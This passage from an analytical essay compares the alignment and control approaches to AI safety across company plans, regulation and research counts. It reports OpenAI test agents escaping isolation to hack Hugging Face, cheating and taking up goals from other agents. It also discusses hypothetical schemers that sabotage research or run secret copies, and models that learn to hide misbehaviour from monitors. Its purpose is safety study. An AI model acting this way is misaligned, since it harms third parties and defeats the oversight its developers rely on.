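Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control might instead make the second stage more dangerous. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If it is going badly, a medium-sized accident could frighten people into acting while there is still time. Control might prevent that accident and then fail against a later AI capable of taking over.

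Kulveit assumes that society could cope with the early accidents. He points out that overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, would be hard. He expects that in most cases where a company's safeguards would stop a misaligned AI, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway and taken the danger more seriously afterwards. An attempt that fails inside a company teaches the public much less, because the company has strong reasons to play it down. He expects companies to issue vague announcements that their safety systems worked as designed.

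Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every ten years but not those that come every fifty. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage. A critic answered that Kulveit would leave the existing houses to flood because he expects people to build more of them. Kulveit said that he was not advocating deliberate accidents. But his argument does imply that preventing some accidents has a downside, which is uncomfortable if people would die in them.

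A defender of control doubted that the useful kind of accident was likely. The AI would have to be strong enough to escape and cause obvious damage but too weak to have a real chance of taking over, and it would have to act anyway instead of waiting. A more patient AI might sabotage research or secretly run copies of itself inside the company. Outsiders would not see this, and without control the company might miss it too. On this view, control should produce more evidence of misalignment.

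Kulveit replied that seeking power secretly is much harder than seeking it openly, so even quite clever AIs may make visible mistakes. His examples included Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed users in 2023, and aviation, where fatal accidents led governments to regulate problems that people in the industry already knew about. The defender did not think Sydney had much changed society's response to AI.

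The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 gives Kulveit's argument some support, because it was a public incident involving AIs that were far too weak to take over. But those agents were trying to complete a task, so their behaviour provides little evidence about how openly a schemer would act.

The two-stage model gives an idea of how large Kulveit's effect would have to be. In the example with risks of 30% and 20%, control raises the chance of surviving the first stage from 70% to about 82%. If people became complacent and the second risk rose to 32%, the benefit would disappear:

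0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 56%

In the example with risks of 10% and 99%, the second risk would have to rise only to about 99.05%. Kulveit's argument is therefore most worrying for people who already think superintelligence will probably be a disaster.

Much also depends on who finds out when an AI misbehaves. Kulveit doubted that a company would shut down a model after catching it sabotaging the company's work, and outsiders cannot demand a shutdown if they never hear about the sabotage. Companies could preserve some of the incident's value as a warning by publishing enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious the attempt was, though a failed attempt would probably frighten people less than an accident.

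## How have AI companies and governments used the two framings?

Wentworth and Shlegeris were arguing about where researchers should put extra effort. A company already training powerful models has less choice, because it has to decide now what its newest model should be allowed to access. The large developers therefore use both framings, but at different points. Governments use the same terms, sometimes to mean quite different things.

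### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind set out its safety plan in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AIs, with no single one at fault. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

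On this account, an AI is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give a confident answer that it knows is wrong but that passes human checking. An AI that overloads a power line because nobody told it the line needed repair has only made a mistake. The distinction is not sharp, because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. They also count an AI as misaligned if training has taught it to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good.

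The first line of defence is alignment. Developers use AI to help people judge a model's work, train the model on those judgements, and look for the kinds of task where the model needs more oversight to behave well in new situations. The second line is control, a term Shah and colleagues also use. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security that resembles Redwood's suspect employee. Developers limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, so that it cannot cause severe harm even if the training has failed.

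Alignment training can undermine the monitoring that control relies on. If developers penalise a model for whatever a monitor catches, the model may only get better at hiding bad behaviour, as in Greenblatt's example of adversarial training. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to monitor training without using the monitor's warnings as a training signal.

The plan covers systems about as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It also assumes that AI abilities will not jump suddenly, although they may grow very fast. These limits resemble the ones Redwood set for control.

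Alignment is the first line of defense in DeepMind's plan, but the safety argument needs both lines, as in Redwood's multiplication. Rohin Shah, the first author, had argued a year earlier that most safety projects could serve either aim, and the plan likewise lists interpretability and safer design among the things that can strengthen both lines. Both lines will also depend on AI overseers as models become too capable for humans to oversee. This is a weakness because an unreliable overseer could give bad feedback in training and then miss the resulting bad behavior once the model is in use.

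### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's older framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, starts from what a model can do, and its rules for release and development apply regardless of the model's motives. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model with a "High" level of some dangerous ability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

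In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model from training to release. It combines four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The balance between them changes as the model nears public release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

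| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet and OpenAI's code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | With customers | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

During research, the case that a model is safe rests on control. OpenAI holds that researchers do not yet know enough for the company to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains its leading models without internet access and monitors all their output. Once employees start using a model, the case depends more on alignment, because the model cannot read the company's messages and edit its code while isolated.

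This arrangement is sensible, but it makes OpenAI rely more heavily on a model's motives as the model gains access to more people and systems. The review between stages is therefore very important. OpenAI tests alignment before a model leaves isolation, partly by replaying records of employees' coding sessions to see how the model behaves. Replayed work may look more natural than an invented scenario, but a model could still recognise it as a test. OpenAI partly allows for this by continuing to monitor all internal use of its leading models.

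OpenAI has also built a faster off switch, a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An incident in September suggests that giving the order may take much longer. After a model in training gained limited internet access, monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. Wiener's point from 1960, that operators may not know when to turn a machine off, still applies even when they receive a warning within minutes.

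OpenAI ties these protections together with safety cases. In September 2026 it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of a leading model that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews.

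In a safety case, a company could argue that its model wouldn't attack (the alignment framing), that it couldn't (the control framing), or some of each. Writing the safety case should make the company state which claim it is relying on, so that a reviewer can ask for evidence for that claim.

### Anthropic's policy and its constitution

Anthropic mostly covers the two framings in separate documents. Its constitution describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, which is alignment work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards as models become more capable. *Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong*, an essay critical of all the large developers, quotes an update to the policy that commits the company not to train or deploy models without "adequate safeguards".

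In those passages, the formal safety argument rests on safeguards. If a model has a more dangerous ability, the company must meet a stricter standard, even if the model has a good character. This resembles a control argument, but much of it concerns human adversaries rather than the model itself. A safeguard that stops a thief from stealing a model, or a user from getting help with a weapon, may do nothing to stop a model that is working against the company.

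Anthropic mixes the framings more in practice than this division suggests. Its sabotage tests and its audits of models' internal processing, for example, could support either kind of argument. But the quoted policy gives less guidance than OpenAI's three stages about when the company may rely on a model's motives.

### "Loss of control" is a risk, "control" is a method

Official texts frequently use the word "control", and readers who know it from Redwood's work will often misread them. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) lists "loss of control" as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The code names misalignment as one possible source of this risk.

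A developer could reduce the risk of loss of control by training a model to accept correction, which is alignment work, or by isolating the model or not building it. A company that reports progress on loss of control therefore may or may not be doing control research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" similarly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning, which includes losing control of a car on ice.

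The first *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses control as the name of a research field. It divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment by monitoring them and intervening. Most alignment work falls under development. Because these categories follow the order in which engineers do the work, monitoring a deployed system counts as control even if the system is fully aligned, and the hostile model Redwood plans for is only one of the problems that monitoring might catch.

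*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" because people cannot predict what advanced models will do, which makes the models hard to use for defence and other work where lives are at stake. This unpredictability is a problem whether or not a model is scheming. The plan uses "alignment" in a political sense when it calls for officials to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

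The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps closer to researchers' usage. It has a control team, and its Alignment Project covers both framings. But its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to the "practices and controls" that developers most urgently need, using "controls" as security and auditing do, to cover almost any protective measure. AISI argues that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. It says it wants to help the industry develop good practice rather than impose requirements.

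Companies also give "control" other meanings. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "Human control" as a principle and explains it as developing AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals". This is a political aim, and an AI could fail to meet it while obeying all its owners' orders.

Legal definitions have practical effects that these slogans lack. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU code and a California law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal use that creates risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That wording puts a model's resistance to oversight in a document written for regulators. It is less clear about what happens to an unreleased model that a company is only testing, which became an important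 question two months later.

### One attack and several remedies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when some of its agents got past the barriers meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. People soon described the event in ways that implied different remedies.

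METR treated the attack as a misalignment incident. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and how they reasoned, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, so the incident fits DeepMind's definition of misalignment well. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, and METR did not recommend any, but it encouraged companies to bring in independent researchers early when such incidents happen. Greenblatt's involvement shows that control researchers also want to know about motives, even though they try not to depend on the answer.

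The European Commission approached the event as a question of containment. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. This question directs attention to barriers and procedures, though it is not yet a recommendation. Regulators can inspect barriers and procedures more easily than what an AI wants.

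The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposite view in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, arguing that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models become more capable. He wrote that developers have to fix the training that produces such behaviour, and that they do not know how. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about safeguards in 2001, but Mowshowitz could cite an actual attack.

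OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports both readings. It describes agents that cheated, persisted with impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. Training had rewarded some similar cheating. But the company had also left out protections it used elsewhere. Its monitors were not running on these tests, and OpenAI estimates that its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

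Another of its findings is hard to place under either heading. In a later test based on the same kind of task, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, without retraining, when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These surroundings changed what a model tried to do as well as what it could do, which makes it harder to describe motives as fixed inside the model. The finding is also a little worrying, because somebody could run the same model without those surroundings.

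OpenAI's remedies mainly address security and alignment. To improve security, it is strengthening isolation, testing the barriers continuously and requiring monitoring for more of its research. People who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. To improve alignment, it is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, and training them to stay within their permissions and distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

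The second group would have been useful even if the barriers had held, because an agent that stops when it cannot finish a task also causes less trouble in ordinary office work. The first group would still help if the new training taught agents to stop only in situations like those OpenAI had anticipated. OpenAI acknowledged that future incidents might not resemble this one.

OpenAI put more emphasis on security when it addressed governments. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* presents the attack as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. It recommends that governments require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. It also mentions alignment, but good motives in an AI are much harder to require by law than security measures such as protecting passwords.

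### Are company plans now mainly about control?

*Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong* argues that companies increasingly treat alignment itself as a problem of control. According to the paper, they mostly work on constraining and monitoring systems they don't fully trust, and neglect the question of what it would mean for an AI to behave well. As a result, they treat misuse, manipulation and self-improvement alike as cases of too little control, without asking why each one arises.

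Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The essay cites OpenAI's capability thresholds and layered defences against hackers as evidence, but these deal largely with harmful users. It calls DeepMind's plan a "two-track control stack", but the first track is training an aligned model. If training and human feedback count as control, then almost all alignment research since 2017 was control research. The complaint that companies ignore causes also doesn't fit DeepMind well, since its plan sorts risks by cause.

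A survey of the field in 2025, quoted in the essay, describes the prevailing strategy as a mixture of the two framings: "a stack of alignment and control techniques everyone admits are individually weak". The change in how DeepMind's researchers justify interpretability is better evidence of a shift toward control. According to the essay, they used to present it as a possible foundation for alignment and now stress more modest uses, such as monitoring models and finding faults. OpenAI's decision to rely mainly on isolation and monitoring during research is stronger evidence still, because the company has said outright that alignment alone is not yet enough to support the argument for safety.

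But OpenAI did not reduce its alignment work when it reached that conclusion. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and would "invest aggressively in alignment research". Such promises are easy to make, but OpenAI also took the harder steps of pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment and checked its safeguards.

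The resources companies devote to control and alignment would show their priorities better than their wording does, but the published figures cover only control. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a lot for a safeguard. The company gives no comparable figure for alignment training, and the two would be hard to separate anyway, because the same tests can help to train a model and to guard against it.

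Published frameworks probably make control look more dominant than it is. They are meant to state what a company will do if a model is dangerous, and promises about isolation or monitoring are easier to check than promises about values. Someone who read only Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec would instead conclude that companies mostly work on how an AI should behave.

The people responsible for these plans do not seem to regard control as a replacement for alignment. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on the dangers of more capable AI. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, describes alignment techniques as inadequate and monitoring as starting to fail. Its proposals include slowing down and investing more in alignment, partly by automating the research. If monitoring is failing too, a company has little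 reason to rely on control alone.

Mowshowitz makes a more persuasive criticism of company plans. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, about an earlier disclosure, he praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model to build new safeguards and called control a fine additional layer of defence. But he complained that developers now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes a practical problem for a planned use. A company could spend a great deal on alignment and still fall into that habit.

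If a company withheld a model because the model's motives still looked bad, even though the company believed it could contain the model, that would be a clear sign that it had avoided the habit. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run comes fairly close. But OpenAI was also waiting to validate its safeguards, so the hold does not show what it would have done if evidence of alignment had been the only thing missing.

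## Did the change of framing change what researchers work on?

Company plans show which safety arguments developers are willing to publish, but not what most researchers work on. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the most detailed count of that work so far. It used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

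The subjects of safety research also changed. Interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, and agent foundations, the mathematical work that MIRI began, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The numbers behind these percentages don't support the conclusion that control has replaced alignment.

### Shares and papers

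With only 34 papers in 2020, each was worth about three percentage points. Silva and Oduro warn that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers. Their percentages convert back into roughly these numbers of papers:

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 if every subject had grown equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 | 716 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 | about 770 | 226 |
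| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 226 |
| Everything else | 3 | about 90 | 113 |

The last column shows each 2020 figure multiplied by the growth of the whole field (1,282 / 34 ≈ 37.7). Agent foundations went from six papers to eight, and its output stayed at about six a year throughout, for a total of 37 over the six years. Its share fell sharply because the field added hundreds of papers on other topics. Interpretability also lost share, although its output grew more than twentyfold.

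The group that rose to 60% is called "Capability Control & Unlearning" in Silva and Oduro's taxonomy, but the name is misleading. Of its 1,206 papers over the six years, 422 are about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Another 398 are about alignment training, which Bostrom would have called motivation selection. Most of the rest concern adversarial robustness, safeguards or tests for harmful answers.

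Only two of the 2,182 safety papers have control as their main subject. Adding the papers on monitoring, scheming, dangerous capabilities and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) brings the total to 48, or 2.2%. Much of the growth was probably work on chatbots. Silva and Oduro link the growth to the deployment of chatbots. One of the most common terms for harm in safety abstracts is "jailbreak", a trick in which the user is the adversary and gets a model to break its rules.

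The method could easily miss some control research because it gives each paper only one main subject. A paper that tests an interpretability tool as a monitor for hostile models, for example, might count only as interpretability. A second language model assigned the same broad subject group as the first in 85% of cases. This agreement is high enough to trust a gap of several hundred papers, but not a category with only two papers.

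Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from companies' safety frameworks and from research agendas published in 2025. That definition probably fits papers from 2025 better than papers from 2020, which would exaggerate the growth. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition that includes robustness and uncertainty. Only 27% of the papers it counted as safety also met Silva and Oduro's definition, according to their comparison of the two studies.

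### What earlier reviews found

Many reviews of older papers have a different problem, because they search for particular terms. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for work published between 1985 and 2019 and found that value alignment had grown suddenly "from relative obscurity". This fits the spread of the phrase after 2014, but such a search will find more papers when researchers adopt its terms, even if they are doing the same work as before.

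In a 2020 review from the University of Zagreb, Juric and colleagues also called value alignment the most important long-term topic, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky and MIRI had given for not relying on containment. But interpretability contributed more to the field's growth than any other topic. They add that much interesting research never reaches journals or conferences, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, which may partly explain the low count for agent foundations.

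*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers found in a search on 1 November 2023, a month before Redwood's first control paper, so it shows what researchers were working on just before the control agenda. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, a problem that has little to do with either framing. Despite its name, the review's category "lack of control enforcement" mostly covers alignment research. Its main subject is agents whose goals differ from people's preferences, and its leading example is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT.

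Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also worry about a different framing, that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They think it may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. That is plausible, but a review of published papers can't measure how many researchers stayed out of the field because of it.

The division between safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, is easier to measure. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. The most connected 1% of authors appeared in 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the fields. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the subjects overlap a good deal. They treat alignment and control as parts of the same field, but their method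 should be able to detect whether control researchers are becoming a separate community.

The vocabulary of safety research changed more than its evidence did. Silva and Oduro, who were studying whether the field addresses anti-Black racism, found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. The share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people or social groups was 10.6% from 2020 to 2022 and 11.3% from 2023 to 2025, compared with 78% of ethics papers over the whole period. Part of the gap comes from their definitions, which classify most work on social bias as ethics. But the definitions were the same in every year, so they don't explain why the safety share hardly changed while the field grew so fast.

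### Staff and training places

Staff counts can include people who publish mainly on forums. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, up from about 300 in 2022. It lists 11 in AI control (ten at Redwood and one at the small organisation Luthien) and eight in agent foundations. MIRI had another ten in agent foundations, but the list marks that work as closed in 2024, and a companion list then classifies MIRI as an advocacy organisation. The group most associated with agent foundations therefore turned to advocacy rather than control.

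These figures are rough estimates from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and each organisation is given a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability and all 50 at AISI as evaluation, although both organisations had dedicated control teams by the spring of 2025. The analysis also assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, so it cannot show when people moved from one subject to another.

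*I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a forum post from July 2026, estimates that about 40 of 750 technical researchers at established organisations work on control (5%) and about 180 on alignment (24%). About 70% work on neither. Control's share is almost three times what it was in the previous year's count, 11 out of 604, but some of the increase must be people whom the older list had put elsewhere, because the post adjusted the older figures by judgement and appears to count people by what they work on.

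Training programmes influence what newcomers work on. MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research, supported 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of their presentations featured interpretability and that the organisers planned to reduce its dominance. MATS did so for the winter of 2025 by giving a larger share to evaluations and to "oversight & control". MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists AI control first among the topics for hands-on research in the winter of 2027.

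This is some of the best evidence that control, as a recognised category, attracted people to new work, but it is limited. MATS grouped control with oversight, and some of the new places may have gone to projects that others would call alignment. SPAR, which also matches newcomers with mentors, listed 137 projects in the spring of 2026. One, at Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acts. It is tagged as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

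### Using the names to recruit

Some researchers have used the two names to argue about who should work on what. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, a post written in response to Redwood's work, guessed that its readers should be split about equally between the two. It put the chance that an alignment researcher would do more good in control at roughly 45%. It compared relying on alignment alone to running a hedge fund that hires loyal people but lets them take its trading strategies home.

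The post attributed much of the neglect of control to the idea of a "pivotal act", a single decisive action by which an aligned AI would make the world safe. Someone who expects such an act needs an AI they can trust with enormous power, but a much less trusted AI is still useful if safety comes from many smaller steps. The author apparently spent most of their time on a theoretical alignment agenda, and the equal split never happened. By the 2026 estimate, more than four times as many people worked on alignment as on control.

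The 2026 post called for increasing that ratio to about eight to one. It also complained that people judge the two fields by different standards. They accept that control only has to work for a while, but they still tend to ask whether the methods of alignment, the older field, would work on a superintelligence. A reader who had favoured control admitted to this double standard and said the post had made them reconsider.

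That is a framing effect in the strict sense, since the project's name changed the standard of success a researcher applied to it. But it is only one person's comment on a forum, and other readers still thought the post undervalued control.

### What else could have changed the work?

Several other things changed at about the same time as the vocabulary. Each would lead one to expect a somewhat different pattern.

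| Possible cause | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New vocabulary | People change subject after meeting the new idea, even if the models are the same | MATS gave oversight and control a larger share after 2023 |
| Language models | Work on chatbots grows soon after their release, whatever people call it | Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 |
| Funding | A subject grows after someone pays for places and jobs | Funders' enthusiasm for mentors affected the number of MATS places |
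| Company interests | Work that improves products grows first | Red-teaming and alignment training far outnumber control at conferences |
| Incidents | Work increases after a public failure | Control researchers held their second conference before the attack on Hugging Face |
| Shorter forecasts | Long-term theory loses ground to quick, partial safeguards | Agent foundations stayed small while control began |

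The spread of language models is the largest part of the explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a conference paper can easily take a year from idea to acceptance, so a large rise in 2024 is about what we would expect. Redwood's first control paper came out in December 2023, too late to have caused much of it. The three largest evaluation organisations in the staff count, AISI, METR and Apollo Research, also date from 2023. Together they had about 100 staff by 2025, far more than the control organisations.

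Language models made it possible to test safeguards against a model that researchers assumed to be hostile, but the tests seemed worth running only because of an argument about future models. Redwood thought GPT-4 was too weak to scheme, and no one had yet had to stop a scheming model.

The growth of alignment training fits company interests especially well. A reader of the 2026 post suggested that it is easier to get people to work on near-term alignment than on control, because companies already want better-behaved models for both safety and competitive reasons. The conference papers are consistent with this, since 820 were on red-teaming or alignment training and two were on control.

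It is less clear whether control also suits companies. Some critics fear that control, like RLHF, would make AI more profitable and a pause harder to achieve. But safeguards that would work against a hostile model are expensive, and outsiders can check them, so a company that cared only about releasing quickly would do better to say that its model had behaved well in tests. Companies have more reason to want control now that agents do much of their work. If commercial interest is the main reason control research is growing, that research should grow fastest at the companies that rely most on agents.

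Incidents explain little of what happened before 2026. ControlConf took place in April of that year, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack may well have increased interest, but the available data are too early to show this, since the conference papers end in 2025 and the latest staff estimate dates from the beginning of July 2026.

The effect of funding is harder to separate from the effect of ideas. Silva and Oduro describe a 2023 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, which treats researchers in alignment, control, interpretability, evaluation and governance as one community. Its members share methods and a concern with catastrophic risk, have overlapping sources of funding, and have worked mainly outside universities. In such a community, an argument can reach researchers, mentors and funders at the same time.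 Funding may therefore be one way a framing affects research, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a rival explanation.

The community was also small enough for one programme to influence its research. MATS had about 60 places when it estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. Its organisers worried about steering the field by accident, and they tried to choose a varied set of mentors in case some research agendas failed.

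The effect of the framing is also hard to separate from expectations about powerful AI. Steady progress in language models may have changed research partly by making the control framing more convincing.

### Which came first, the word or the work?

MIRI and Christiano already had their research programmes when "alignment" replaced "control" in the 2010s, so the new word can't have caused that work. It could still have influenced the much larger number of people who entered the field after 2018 and first learned of the subject as "alignment".

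The biggest change in what researchers worked on came later, and a change of name cannot explain it, because researchers called both the earlier and the later work alignment. Richard Ngo, who was working at OpenAI when he wrote *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, recalls that the AI safety movement's technical enthusiasm was typically more about decision theory or agent foundations than about machine learning. By 2025 a typical alignment paper at a conference was about training a language model.

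The control agenda developed in a different order. Redwood introduced the name and the first experiments together in December 2023, and most of the agenda's growth came afterwards. Some of the thinking was older. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes the AI companies' best guess at a plan as using "minimally-aligned" AIs to help with alignment research when time was short, and calls this a plan for scalable alignment. Redwood's plan had the same purpose but allowed for the possibility that the AIs were hostile.

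MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists control research among the topics of the 2023–24 programme, so a few newcomers may have been working on it almost as soon as it had a name. MATS could also have applied the label to their projects later. Either way, the timing fits the view that the new framing drew people into control research. Their number was small, perhaps 40 at established organisations by mid-2026.

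Interpretability is a useful comparison because it did well under both framings. It drove the field's growth before 2020, dominated the MATS presentations in 2023–24 and was the largest single subject at the conferences over the whole period. Google DeepMind's researchers changed how they justified it but kept studying it.

A framing may also change how researchers test their ideas, even when the topic stays the same. In the discussion of the 2026 post, one reader argued that the most fruitful interpretability research has borrowed its tests from control, by checking whether a method can expose the hidden faults of a model organism. Such a paper still counts as interpretability, so to find out how common the practice is, someone would have to go back through the papers and record whether each method was tested against a model that was trying to defeat it.
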